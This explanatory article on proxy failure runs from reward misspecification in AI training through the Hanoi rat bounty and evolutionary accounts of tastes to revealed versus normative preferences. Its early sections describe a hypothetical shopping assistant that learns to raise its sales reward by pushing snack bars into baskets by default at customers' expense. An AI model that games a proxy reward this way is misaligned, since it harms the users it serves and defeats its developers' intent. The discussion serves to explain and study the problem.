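# Conflicting objectives when a reward is a proxy for human wants, wellbeing and evolutionary fitness

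## What does it mean for a reward to stand for several objectives at once?

In machine learning, a reward is the number that a system is trained to increase. Developers usually choose it because it tends to rise when something they care about goes well. That outcome is often hard to observe, such as whether an answer was true or whether a customer was glad of a purchase. The measurable stand-in is called a proxy, and the outcome it is meant to track is its target. The target may itself be a loose stand-in for something else, so a system can serve one objective at the expense of another while its reward keeps going up.

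Suppose an online grocery shop has a shopping assistant, a program that recommends products, and gives it one point for every sweet snack bar it sells. The shop records a sale whenever someone pays for a bar. Most sales result from a want, a motivational state that moves a person to seek something, whether or not having it is enjoyable or good for them. But sales are an imperfect measure of wants, since a person may buy the bar for a colleague, or want one badly and not buy it. Sales also differ in how much they add to the buyer's wellbeing, meaning how well her life goes for her. Philosophers disagree about what wellbeing consists in, but on most accounts a bar eaten halfway through a long walk adds more to it than the fifth bar of an evening.

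*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) describes sweetness as a proxy for nutritional value. Receptors in the mouth bind to molecules of a certain shape and send a signal that the brain uses to estimate what a food is worth. Those receptors evolved to respond to energy-dense sugars, which helped the people who ate them survive and have children. The sale is therefore also indirectly linked to evolutionary fitness, the expected contribution of an organism or gene to later generations.

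A reward of one point per bar doesn't reflect any of these differences. A sale to the walker adds a point, and so does a sale to someone who had asked the assistant to help her eat less sugar. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call it compression when a simple score gives the same value to behaviours that differ in ways people care about. The points count only sales, so the shop can treat them as evidence of customers' wants or wellbeing only while those rise and fall with sales.

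### How a reward trains a system

The assistant makes a recommendation, the shop's software computes the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the assistant's internal parameters to make recommendations that earned higher rewards more likely. Over many rounds, the assistant comes to do whatever has tended to sell bars. The procedure does not require it to represent hunger, health or the customer. When there are no sales from which to compute a reward, developers can use human comparisons instead. A person picks the better of two answers to the same question, and developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a second model that predicts which output people would prefer. They then train the first model to score well on those predictions.

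Wang and colleagues define this gap formally. Let $r^*(x,y)$ measure how well output $y$ in situation $x$ matches what the developers want, and let $\tilde r(x,y)$ be the reward they can compute. The reward is misspecified whenever $\tilde r$ does not preserve the ordering given by $r^*$. A reward can therefore assign the wrong value to every output without being misspecified, as long as it never ranks a worse output above a better one.

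A reward model can rank answers wrongly for several reasons. Its predictions stand for people's choices, and those choices stand for the quality of the answers. Developers also have only finitely many comparisons to fit it to, and *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) notes that this alone makes it an imperfect proxy. Some developers replace the human judges with another AI model. Wang and colleagues observe that the new system then learns from a compressed version of the judge's own approximation of human values. This is a chain of proxies, in which one proxy stands for another.

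*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes two gaps: the trained system does not fully satisfy its training objective, and that objective is at best a proxy for the true goal. The snack assistant could therefore disappoint the shop by selling fewer bars than it might have, or by selling many that customers regret buying. Better training helps with the missed sales, but it does not reduce the regretted purchases and may increase them.

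### Two senses of "proxy for"

An engineer who rewards sales has a target in mind, can say what it is, and can change the reward if it turns out to be misleading. Sweetness, by contrast, came to stand for calories through natural selection, without anyone choosing it. People whose tastes drew them to energy-rich food left more descendants, and the tastes spread.

John and colleagues use the word "proxy" for both engineered and evolved systems, and openly defend doing so. Biologists have long described organisms as if they had goals, a practice called teleonomy, because such descriptions are short and predict well even where nothing in the organism represents the goal. For example, a peahen may choose mates as if to maximise the fitness of her offspring without having that aim. But evolution has no intentions, so when a taste for sugar stops tracking reproduction, no one has failed by their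 own standard, as a shop owner has when sales stop tracking what the owner hoped for.

Natural selection and reward also work at different speeds. Ainslie (2024), in a commentary on the article, points out that natural selection is slow, so the goals of behaviour have to depend on patterns of reward within a lifetime. A person choosing a snack responds to sweetness and to what happened the last time she ate one. Her ancestors' reproductive record explains why sweetness is rewarding, but it plays no further part in the choice.

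Past reproductive success produced a taste for sugar, which leads to a want for this bar, then to a sale, and then to the assistant's reward. Wellbeing is a standard for judging outcomes rather than a step in this causal chain, so the sale, the want, wellbeing and fitness don't form a single series in which each stands in for the next. Selection favoured whatever drives led to descendants, whether or not those drives were pleasant or made people's lives go well. One can still apply the standard of wellbeing to any point in the chain, including the want, the purchase and the assistant.

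We can judge a want by what it did for evolutionary fitness or by whether satisfying it is good for the person, and the two judgments may differ. John and colleagues build their account to work with either standard, and they add that reducing human goals to biological fitness would be neither accurate nor desirable.

### The rat bounty of Hanoi

*Dead rats*, by John and colleagues, introduces its general framework with an episode from colonial Vietnam. In the spring of 1902, French officials in Hanoi feared bubonic plague and offered rat catchers a payment for every dead rat. Deliveries soared, but the rats underground seemed as numerous as ever. When the corpses became a nuisance, the officials began to pay for tails instead and opened the scheme to the public at one cent a tail. Thousands of tails came in. Then rats without tails began to appear in the city, perhaps left alive to breed,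 and some residents started farming rats for the bounty. According to John and colleagues, the city ended the programme, people released their now worthless rats, and the rat population surged.

Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre* repeats a figure of 20,112 rats killed on a single day in June 1902, but warns that the records are disorganised and incomplete and the details fuzzy. The story is therefore more useful for illustrating a mechanism than for measuring it.

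The framework has four terms:

- The regulator is whatever pursues a goal by giving feedback: in Hanoi, the colonial government.
- The goal is the state of affairs the regulator seeks, here fewer rats.
- The agents are whatever the feedback acts on, here the people bringing in rats.
- The proxy is the output the regulator uses to approximate the goal, first corpses and then tails.

The episode is a standard illustration of Goodhart's law, which is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart described the problem in monetary policy in 1975. John and colleagues prefer the term "proxy failure", modeled on "market failure", for cases where the proxy diverges from the goal, even if only partly.

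The residents of Hanoi knew what they were doing, but the framework does not require agents to act knowingly. An agent can be passive, as long as it can yield the proxy in more than one way and feedback can favour some ways over others. When John and colleagues apply the framework to social media, the company is the regulator, clicks and time on the platform are the proxy, and the agents are the videos. The platform selects among them by showing the ones that draw clicks. For the shopping assistant, the agents are the different habits of recommendation it might acquire, and training selects among them by sales.

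### Why regulators use proxies at all

The officials might have done better to reward what they wanted, but John and colleagues argue that this is rarely possible, for reasons that apply to much more than rats.

The most obvious reason to reward a proxy is limited observation, or "legibility". Nobody could continuously count the rats in a city's sewers. Even with such a count, officials could not have used it to pay individuals, because a fall in the total does not show who caused it, and each resident could have left the work to the others. A shop would find it at least as hard to observe a buyer's wellbeing.

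People are also limited in how well they can predict what a reward will lead to. A perfect proxy would have to reflect every consequence of anything an agent might do, including in circumstances that have not yet arisen. The officials who switched from rat corpses to tails solved a disposal problem but did not foresee that rats can live without their tails.

The remaining reason is that a regulator has to choose between options. To choose consistently, so that preferring A to B and B to C goes with preferring A to C, it must be able to rank them, and such a ranking can be expressed by giving each option a single number. That number may summarise a great deal of information. John and colleagues concede that some goals, particularly those of whole societies, do not fit on one scale, but a regulator that wants consistent decisions ends up with one anyway. A reward that includes more of what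 matters therefore still has to trade one objective against another. If the shop added points for customer satisfaction and for nutrition, it would still have to decide how many bars sold offset one regretted purchase.

### When the pressure arises

John and colleagues name two conditions under which pressure towards proxy failure appears. First, feedback based on the proxy must have consequences for the agents, and the pressure grows with the stakes. Second, the system must be complex enough that the causes of the proxy and of the goal only partly overlap. Some actions then serve both, such as the assistant suggesting a bar to a hungry customer who enjoys it. Others serve only the goal, such as telling a customer that she already has three bars at home. Still others raise only the proxy, such as putting a bar in every basket by default and leaving the customer to remove it. Rewarding the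 proxy favours both the suggestion and the default, and discourages the reminder. Actions that raise only the proxy also often seem to take less effort, which makes the search more likely to find them.

It is not settled how widely this argument applies. John and colleagues say nobody has yet rigorously tested the hypothesis that more complex systems leave more room for divergence, and they are unsure what a formal model of the unified mechanism would look like. Formal results exist for particular settings, though, including AI training, where the mathematics of divergence is better developed.

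They also say outright that pressure on a proxy does not guarantee that it will fail. Braganza, one of the four, had earlier made a stronger claim, calling corruption "inevitable" in the title of *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (2018). The later article describes what can keep a proxy from failing. A signal may be so closely tied to the goal that it is impossible to fake. A proxy may inflate, as school grades have, so that everyone needs more of it, and in some cases still separate the better from the worse. A regulator may tolerate some noise. Or selection may act on the regulators themselves, so that those with badly diverging proxies do not last.

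A proxy can also diverge from its goal to different degrees. It may only become less informative, or optimising it may make the outcome worse, as when Hanoi's bounty on rats led people to breed them. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the term overoptimisation for the second case in AI training, defining it as a regime in which increasing the proxy reward strictly decreases the true reward.

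A measure can also be poor from the start, for reasons unrelated to optimisation. Braganza, John and colleagues (2024) call this open proxy failure in *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity*, their reply to commentators. They reserve closed proxy failure for a proxy that gets worse because agents are rewarded or selected on it. The two can need opposite remedies, because relying more on a crude measure may still bring the goal closer, while relying more on one that optimisation is corrupting tends to make the damage worse.

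### Goals inside goals

Regulators are often agents in some larger system. John and colleagues give the example of a company whose management wants profit and rewards the sales department for revenue. The department takes revenue as its goal and rewards its staff for the number of telephone calls they make. The staff keep their calls short to make more of them, and lose sales that longer conversations would have won. The department and its staff each pursue the proxy that the level above them rewards.

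Natural selection has produced something similar. Passing on genes depends on finding food, escaping predators and attracting mates, and each of these has become a goal with its own proxies, such as sweetness for food. The snack bar is also part of a commercial stack. Its sale is the assistant's reward and the shop's proxy for profit. In Braganza's account, profit in turn serves as the wider economy's measure of value to consumers.

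Stacks of this kind can correct themselves, up to a point. If the calls stop producing revenue, or the revenue stops producing profit, the company may go bankrupt, so managers who see that coming have a strong reason to fix the measure. John and colleagues call this a proxy cascade, because the constraint at the top passes down to the levels below. But it protects only what the top level selects for. Competition will hurt a shop whose assistant sells bars at a loss, but not necessarily one whose assistant sells them profitably to people who would be better off without them.

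Anyone who claims that a proxy has failed has to specify which objective it failed to serve. For example, the artificial sweetener aspartame binds to the sweetness receptor and tastes about two hundred times as sweet as sugar, so sweetness no longer tracks energy. This is a failure of the function for which the receptor evolved, but a success for a dieter who chooses the sweetener to avoid calories. John and colleagues count it as a case of people using a lower-level failure for their own ends.

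Pernu (2024), in *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, argues more generally that whether a proxy fails or succeeds depends on the broader view one takes of the system. Braganza and colleagues accept that for any system one can find some goal by which nothing has gone wrong. But they disagree with the view, which they read in Pernu, that the larger system is always the right one to judge from. For example, a market is a larger system than a customer, but they argue that where the pursuit of profit works by bypassing what customers want for themselves, profit is the goal that should give way.

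## Why do human wants not aim at evolutionary fitness?

When someone eats a snack bar because it tastes good, the taste is the proximate cause of her behaviour, meaning the mechanism that produces it at the time. The ultimate cause is the reproductive advantage that a taste for sugar gave her ancestors. The biologist Ernst Mayr made this distinction standard in the 1960s. Both explanations can be true, and neither implies that she eats in order to have descendants.

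*Biological welfare economics* (Burnham and Phelan, 2023) describes all human emotions as products of natural selection whose sole purpose is to change behaviour in ways that maximise relative reproductive success. This is a strong Darwinian claim about why emotions exist, and it leaves little room for feelings that arose as side effects of something else. It would be false as a claim about what people are trying to do. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides drew this distinction by describing organisms as executors of adaptations, which carry out routines that worked for their ancestors and don't calculate what would work now. For example, aspartame still tastes sweet to someone who knows that her diet drink has almost no calories.

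It is less obvious why selection would have produced creatures whose wants don't aim at fitness. Suppose a person's only terminal goal, the one thing she wanted for its own sake, was to have descendants. Eating would then be an instrumental goal, something she wanted only as a means. It seems she should outbreed a rival who simply likes sugar.

### Why people like food for its own sake

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) show in *Information, evolution and utility* that someone who fully understood the world's causes and probabilities would do best, in evolutionary terms, by wanting only descendants. Nobody has that understanding, so tastes for food and sex are useful.

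The model reduces life to one decision. A person can accept an option, such as a chance to eat, or reject it. If she accepts, she succeeds with probability $p$, where success means surviving long enough to reproduce. If she rejects, she succeeds with probability $q$. She knows neither number and sees only a noisy signal of each. She must use the same rule to turn both signals into estimates, even if the evidence behind them differs, and the results depend on this assumption. Success gives her a utility of 1 and failure gives her 0, while eating gives her $y$ whatever happens afterwards. Mutations produce different values of $y$, and the value that leads to the most successes takes over the population.

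Let $\Delta = p - q$ be the true advantage of eating and $\delta$ her estimate of it. She eats whenever $y + \delta > 0$. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the value of $y$ that maximises fitness satisfies

$$E\{\Delta \mid \delta = -y\} = 0.$$

She should be undecided exactly when, given her evidence, eating and not eating are equally good on average. If her estimates are already right when she thinks the options are equal, then $y = 0$ and she should eat only as a means to success. If she tends to underrate eating when the options are close, a positive $y$ corrects for this.

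In one of their examples, the chance of success after eating is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and she observes it exactly. The chance of success without eating is always one third, but her signal of it is pure noise, also spread evenly between 0 and 1. She takes both signals at face value. When the options look equal to her, eating is better by one sixth on average, and the best value of $y$, the strength of her taste for food, is one third. She succeeds half the time without this taste and about 52.5 per cent of the time with it, against 55.6 per cent for someone who knew the true odds. The taste is a crude correction that sometimes makes her eat when she shouldn't, but it prevents more mistakes than it causes.

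The strength of a want is therefore a poor guide to the importance of its object. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that people who like sex and can work out what leads to it need no separate taste for courtship, however much courtship matters for reproduction. Urges should be hardest to override where a person's own information is least useful. People can partly control their blinking, but nobody can go without it for more than a few seconds, presumably because people rarely have reliable evidence that they should stop.

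A similar argument applies to fear of snakes. Suppose a swamp full of poisonous snakes kills one visitor in a thousand and the other 999 notice nothing, while a poisonous mushroom kills two eaters in a thousand and makes the rest ill. The mushroom is deadlier per encounter, but most people who misjudge it will find out and stop eating it. Someone who misjudges the swamp gets no warning and keeps going back until a snake bites her. A fear that persists even when she believes the swamp is safe therefore protects her more than an equally persistent fear of mushrooms would.

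People have these tastes and fears instead of better beliefs, Samuelson and Swinkels argue, because selection can adjust a taste far more easily than it can install knowledge. Some people like carrots slightly more than others do, and selection can act on that difference however complicated the route from carrots to healthy children. Building in an understanding of what vitamin A does would take trial and error over a vastly larger range of possible brains. People can't learn such things for themselves in time either. Samuelson and Swinkels cite an estimate that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2 per cent of the time, and they credit the economist Arthur Robson with pointing out that descendants are too small a sample to learn from. No one lives long enough to learn from experience which foods lead to more children.

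The model also offers an explanation of temptation. A hunter's judgement that today's hunt is too dangerous is probably worth trusting, because hunting conditions change quickly and he can observe them. His judgement that he can safely pass up a steak in front of him is less reliable, because a famine may follow even many good years. A single fixed liking for steak can't suit both decisions, since one strong enough to make him eat the steak would also send him on dangerous hunts. Fitness is higher if seeing a steak and not eating it feels bad, so that he is drawn more strongly to food in view than to food he would have to go and find. In one worked case, the ideal push towards eating is $3/8$ when the food is in sight and $1/8$ when it isn't, although eating is equally valuable on average in both. A penalty of $1/4$ for leaving visible food makes up the difference.

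A dieter may wish she had never entered the steakhouse, but the model predicts this kind of regret even in the environment where her tastes evolved. Her regret is therefore not, by itself, evidence that modern life has made a once reliable taste unreliable.

The argument depends on the assumption of a single rule for all evidence. Samuelson and Swinkels admit that this is unrealistic if taken literally, but defend it as a simple way to represent brains that process information coarsely. Without it the puzzle disappears, because selection could attach utility to success alone and leave the rest to sound inference. They also illustrate the model with everyday examples but do not test it, so it shows how selection could have favoured a taste for food without showing that this is why people have one. The model also covers only one person's odds at a time. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) show in *Alignment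 by Socialization* that when a whole lineage faces the same risk, selection can favour a mixture of behaviours over the one that gives each individual the best chance.

### Why good fortune wears off

Wanting food does not determine how good it should feel to get it. Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, treat happiness as a measuring instrument that people use to rank their options. They conclude that natural selection would calibrate it to measure success in relative terms.

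An earlier draft, Rayo and Becker (2005), models a forager who decides what to do, such as which tree to climb, and comes home with an amount of fruit $y$ that depends partly on her decision and partly on luck. The fruit gives her happiness $V(y)$, which has a floor and a ceiling because a brain can produce only so much reward. She also can't rank two options if the happiness she expects from them differs by less than a small amount $\varepsilon$.

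Neither limit would matter much without the other. If happiness had no ceiling, selection could make it rise so steeply with each extra fruit that she would never confuse two options. If she could detect any difference in happiness, a shallow slope would work as well as a steep one. With both limits in place, her limited range of feeling is most useful when it covers the differences she is likely to face. Rayo and Becker compare this to the pupil of an eye, which widens in the dark to make the most of small differences in brightness.

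Under these assumptions the best happiness function is a single step. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero, it becomes

$$V(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \ge E[y \mid \text{best choice}] \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In Rayo and Becker's model, a person is as happy as she can be if she gathers at least what she could have expected from the best choice, and as unhappy as she can be if she gathers less. Real feelings change more gradually, and Rayo and Becker obtain smoother, S-shaped curves by assuming that extreme feelings place a burden on the body.

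The reference point moves whenever the best forecast moves. Suppose conditions drift in such a way that yesterday's harvest is the best forecast of today's. Yesterday's harvest then becomes the reference point, and the forager feels good only if she matches or beats it. This is habituation. Suppose instead that everyone nearby shares the same unpredictable good and bad days. Her neighbours' average harvest now reveals how much of her own success she owes to the day, so it becomes the standard of comparison. When both conditions hold, with $\bar y_t$ as the neighbours' average on day $t$, the reference point is

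$$\hat y_t = y_{t-1} + \bar y_t - \bar y_{t-1}.$$

In the model, people get used to their neighbours' success as well as their own. A forager who gathered 10 kilos yesterday and 12 today will be disappointed if her neighbours' average rose from 10 to 13, because she gained less than they did. If everyone gathers the same amounts again the next day, her reference point is 12 and she is no longer disappointed, although she still gathers less than they do.

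The forager's expected happiness is the same in every period, whatever she has achieved before. If her happiness stayed at its maximum after one success, it could not help her tell later good choices from bad ones. A disposition can therefore make someone gather more food every year without making her happier on average. This is one way a disposition can serve fitness without improving wellbeing, even when nothing has gone wrong by the standard of fitness.

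Someone who understood her own habituation might gather less today so that tomorrow's harvest would compare well with it. Rayo and Becker note that people tend to underestimate how far they will adapt, which would keep them trying. On the account in Robson and Samuelson's *The evolution of decision and experienced utility* (2011), expecting too much from success is useful to fitness. They argue that anticipating one's own adjustment distorts choices over time, and that the distortion is smaller if the utility that guides a choice is separate from the utility the person later feels.

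Rayo and Becker cite evidence that habituation and comparison with peers appear in young children and in every known human culture. This supports the view that these tendencies are innate, but it doesn't show that measurement is the reason for them. Other researchers have suggested that habituation protects people from extreme emotional states, and Rayo and Becker think the two accounts may be compatible. They limit their claim to adaptations that evolved in the hunter-gatherer environment and persist today.

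### A search for the best reward

Both of these economic models derive their conclusions by proof. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, instead ran a search by computer. They separated two processes that are easy to confuse. In the inner process a simulated agent lives out its life and learns to increase its reward. In the outer process the researchers try many different reward functions, let agents live with each one, and score it by the fitness those agents achieve. If $h$ is the history of a life and $F(h)$ its fitness, the best reward function is

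$$r^* = \arg\max_r \, E[F(h)],$$

where the average runs over the environments in which an agent might find itself. The agent learns only from $r$. Fitness enters solely through the researchers' choice of $r$.

One experiment used a six-by-six grid world divided by walls into four rooms. Food was always available in one corner and water in another, and their positions varied from one world to the next. An agent that ate stopped being hungry for one time step, and each step without hunger added one point of fitness. Drinking added no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

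Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps. Each function assigned a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and thirst. Some translated fitness directly into reward, with one value for being fed and another for being hungry. Many of the others produced higher fitness. The best gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, and positive rewards for being fed. It therefore penalised thirst, which had no direct effect on fitness. Every function that outperformed the best direct translation of fitness also penalised thirst.

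Fitness was highest when thirst lowered a hungry agent's reward by 0.04, and it dropped when the penalty was outside a narrow range. Some reward functions kept agents free of thirst for much longer than the best one did, but they made drinking so rewarding that the agents didn't eat often enough. Changing only the weight on thirst could therefore turn a helpful proxy for fitness into a harmful one.

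The search included the fitness-based rewards, so the overall winner was certain to do at least as well as they did. The informative result is that it did better. In a follow-up, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues explain that an agent with a simple fitness-based reward could eventually learn to maximise fitness, given enough time, a stable world and a suitable learning method. Other rewards help because lives are short and agents have limited knowledge. This agrees with Samuelson and Swinkels, whom they cite.

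The follow-up also includes a case in which agents with fitness as their reward did much worse than agents that moved at random. Each agent searched for worms at the ends of three short corridors, and could see a worm only when it reached the same square. After each meal, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other corridors. The agent planned as if its current observation contained everything relevant, so its learned model kept predicting food where it had eaten before. Over 10,000 steps, agents rewarded for fitness ate an average of 1.1 worms and then mostly got stuck, while agents that moved at random ate 60.5. The best reward function in effect made the agent curious, with a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on doing things it had not done recently. Agents with this reward ate an average of 408.7 worms.

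The simulated worlds are small, and the researchers chose in advance which features a reward could depend on. In the worm experiment, they included novelty because they expected exploration to help. The simulations therefore confirm that the effect can occur and be large, but they can't show how much of human curiosity arose this way.

### Wants in a changed environment

A want can thus be for something other than fitness and still serve fitness well. The taste for food in Samuelson and Swinkels' model and the penalty for thirst in the simulation both raise fitness in the environments that shaped them. A further problem is evolutionary mismatch, in which a trait that served fitness in the ancestral environment no longer does so in the present one.

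The ethologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleagues showed that artificial objects can provoke a stronger response in birds than the natural objects for which the response evolved. Ethologists call such objects supernormal stimuli. A herring gull chick pecks at the red spot on its parent's bill, which prompts the parent to bring up food. Chicks pecked even more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. Oystercatchers neglected their own eggs and tried to brood an artificial one far larger than any they could lay.

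The oystercatcher's mistake makes sense given what its ancestors encountered. If larger eggs tended to be healthier, birds that preferred the larger of two eggs would have left more chicks. No nest contained a giant plaster egg, so an unlimited preference did no harm, and selection did not favour birds whose preference stopped at a sensible size. A response that was reliable across all past cases can therefore be completely unreliable outside that range.

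*The economics of innate rewards* (Letrouit, 2023), a working paper, applies the same reasoning to shops. Innate rewards, which people feel without learning them, once drew hunter-gatherers to things such as a sweet apple. Firms now make and market most of what people consume, but the triggers of those rewards have not changed. An energy bar with concentrated sugar gives a much larger reward than the apple did, although eating such bars repeatedly is unhealthy. Samuelson and Swinkels likewise see good reason for people to resist the urge to put on twenty pounds of fat before winter, because it reflects past odds of starving that differ from those most of their readers face now.

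Letrouit points out that mismatch can also leave people without a warning they need. Many ancestral dangers tasted bad or hurt, but asbestos, radioactivity and rising carbon dioxide cause no such sensations. The effort of getting things also once restrained consumption, whereas buying something online now takes a click.

Letrouit draws on existing literature rather than new measurements, and she uses survival as her measure, which overlaps only partly with fitness. Someone whose diet gives her heart disease at seventy may lose many years of life, which clearly harms her wellbeing, but her fitness could be almost unchanged because she may have few or no fewer descendants. The desire for sugar is therefore a clearer example of a want that has become bad for people than of one that no longer serves reproduction.

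### Contraception and the birth rate

Contraception is a better example of the gap between wants and reproduction, because it separates sex from births. For most of human history, a desire for sex and attachment to the resulting children would have produced descendants whether or not anyone wanted descendants as such. Reliable contraception lets people satisfy the desire for sex without having children, and knowing that sex can't lead to a child doesn't remove its appeal.

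Falling birth rates seem at first to measure the gap between human wants and evolutionary fitness. The United Nations estimated in 2024 that total fertility worldwide was about 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990. Total fertility is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years and gave birth at the current rate for each age. More than half of all countries were below 2.1, roughly the level at which a population with low mortality replaces itself without migration.

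Such figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that people in rich countries are trying to have as many descendants as they can. They are much weaker evidence of how much people want children. A couple may want three and stop at one because of housing, work, infertility or the lack of a partner at the right time. Total fertility also dips when women postpone births, even if they eventually have just as many children. And modern contraception can't fully explain low fertility, since birth rates in France began to fall in the late eighteenth century.

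Fewer births do not necessarily mean lower fitness either. Fitness depends on later generations, so parents who raise two children with good prospects can leave more grandchildren than parents who have six and lose several. For selection, fitness is also relative to others in the same population. A national average of 1.4 children does not show whether people with a strong desire for sex, or for children, have more or fewer children than others around them.

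### Drives that still work

Most everyday drives are less out of date than these examples suggest. Thirst still gets people to drink before they collapse, and pain still makes them take their hand off a stove. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly without noticing. Samuelson and Swinkels mention the foods that many women come to dislike during pregnancy, some of which contain toxins that can cross the placenta. Women avoided these foods long before anyone knew why. They also argue that unease about a business deal may carry information, because deciding whom to trust was critical throughout human evolution.

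They advise treating a strong feeling as evidence. It suggests either that an action was usually beneficial in the ancestral past or that people's own judgement about it was usually poor. How much weight the feeling deserves depends on whether the relevant circumstances have changed. The circumstances around starvation have plainly changed in rich countries, but the body's vulnerability to toxins that reach a fetus is much the same as it was.

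Modern behaviour depends on culture as well as ancestral drives. In Letrouit's model, people decide partly through innate rewards and partly through beliefs about consequences, which draw on moral values, religion and custom as well as pleasure. Old Order Amish families in the United States are much larger than those of most other Americans. The two groups presumably have much the same innate drives, so their different norms about marriage, work and contraception are a more plausible explanation.

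Selection has also continued. Adults' ability to digest milk spread within the last ten thousand years among populations that kept dairy animals, so a cultural practice changed which genes selection favoured. Contraception could have a comparable effect on wants. Where sex no longer leads reliably to births, how many children people have depends more on how much they want them. If part of the variation in that desire is heritable, selection will tend to strengthen it, though over many generations and only while the circumstances that favour it last.

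## How well do purchases track what people want and what is good for them?

A sale is evidence that someone paid a certain amount for something, but not of how she felt about it or how it turned out for her. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed working from choices alone, without guessing at feelings. If a shopper could afford either a snack bar or an apple and takes the bar, she has revealed a preference for the bar. Her revealed preferences are the ranking of options that an observer can infer from her choices.

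### The case for trusting the market

The usual argument for markets adds that people's choices reflect their interests. Say a bar is worth $2 to a shopper, costs the shop $1 to supply and sells for $1.40. The shopper gains 60 cents and the shop gains 40. If $v$ is the bar's value to the shopper, $p$ its price and $c$ its cost to the shop, the shopper gains $v - p$ and the shop gains $p - c$, so the sale creates $v - c$ in total. Either side would refuse a deal that left it worse off, so a voluntary sale should benefit both.

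Competition strengthens the argument. A rival that can supply the bar for less than $1.40 has a reason to undercut the shop, which pushes the price towards the cost and leaves more of the gain with the buyer. A firm whose products nobody values above their cost loses money and closes. Economists have proved a general version of the argument, called the first welfare theorem. Under its assumptions, no change to the outcome of a competitive market could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. Nobody has to know what is good for shoppers in general, because each shopper judges for herself.

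The argument depends on several conditions. The shopper needs accurate information, since she may be willing to pay $2 only because she thinks the bar is healthier than it is. She also needs enough self-control to choose at the till what she would choose on reflection. The sale must not harm third parties, whose losses do not appear in $v - c$.

Total spending can measure total wellbeing only if buyers also have a comparable ability to pay. A rich man may offer $50 for a bottle of wine while a poor woman can offer only $20 for medicine. Her lower bid reflects her income as well as her need. The welfare theorem doesn't require equal incomes, but it also doesn't imply that the resulting distribution is good.

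### When choices and interests come apart

*How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) contrasts revealed preferences with normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. The researchers are happy to treat the two as identical when a ten-year-old picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, but less willing when a worker puts all her retirement savings into her employer's stock. In surveys, workers on average rate their employer's stock as less risky than a diversified fund, so her choice probably reflects a mistake about risk as well as her tastes.

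"How Are Preferences Revealed?" gives five reasons why the preferences people's choices reveal diverge from their normative preferences, which reflect their actual interests. The clearest evidence concerns passive choice, where people accept the default. At four companies where new employees had to sign up for the retirement savings plan, between 25 and 43 per cent had joined six months after they were hired. When the companies switched to enrolling new employees automatically and letting them opt out, between 86 and 96 per cent were in the plan. Three of the four companies also matched contributions generously, so employees there who didn't join were giving up money.

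In a lecture, Laibson (2010), one of the same economists, compares participation after a year under different arrangements. It was about 50 per cent with a much simplified form, 70 per cent when employees felt they had to make an active choice, and 90 per cent with automatic enrolment. Laibson asks which of these is the normative preference. We can't tell from the participation rates, because each accurately records what people did. The same problem arises when a shop adds a snack bar to every basket by default.

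Complexity also affects choices. Beshears and colleagues cite a finding that participation in savings plans falls by 1.5 to 2 percentage points for every ten extra funds a plan offers. At two firms, offering employees a single preselected savings rate and investment mix raised participation by 10 to 22 points, although all the other options remained available.

People also learn poorly when they get little feedback. Someone who pays a late fee on a rented video soon learns to return videos on time, but a middle-aged worker gets no comparable feedback on whether she is saving enough. Other people's experience seems to be a weak substitute. After Enron, WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt and their employees lost retirement savings, workers at other American firms did little to reduce their holdings of their employers' stock.

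Marketing is the fourth reason purchases may not match what people want. Fees for funds that track the same index of American shares differ by a factor of about ten, and differences in customer service don't explain the gap. Beshears and colleagues are less sure what to make of people who buy Coke but prefer Pepsi in blind tastings. If drinking from a Coke bottle makes them feel good, the brand may be part of what they want.

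The last reason is that people weigh the near future differently from the distant future. Consider an investment, such as a session of exercise, that costs 4 units of effort and brings 6 units of benefit one period later. Suppose a person gives everything after the present moment half weight. Planning ahead, she halves both numbers:

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(4) + \tfrac{1}{2}(6) = 1.$$

The plan looks worthwhile. When the day comes, she feels the cost in full and still halves the benefit:

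$$-4 + \tfrac{1}{2}(6) = -1.$$

She now declines, though she has learned nothing new about the costs or benefits. Her plan and her action reveal opposite preferences. Beshears and colleagues conclude that such cases require an assumption about what is good for her that is not based on her choices.

They still treat behaviour as evidence, and suggest six ways to infer normative preferences, including requiring people to make active decisions, asking them what they prefer, and studying the choices of well-informed people. They consider none of the six ideal. Whether a firm or a government should act on the results is a separate dispute about paternalism.

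### Wanting something without liking it

A person can also want something more than she enjoys it. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson argue that the brain has partly separate systems for wanting a reward (the pull towards it) and liking it (the pleasure of having it).

Their evidence comes mostly from rodents. Rats can't report pleasure, but they lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do. In experiments that began in the late 1980s, Berridge, Robinson and their colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding. But when the researchers put sugar solution into their mouths, the rats licked their lips as much as before. They seemed to have lost the motivation to seek food but not the pleasure of tasting it.

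Mice with a mutation that left extra dopamine active in their brains worked harder for a sweet reward, but their faces showed no greater liking for it. Stimulating opioid receptors in small areas of the brain did increase the facial signs of liking.

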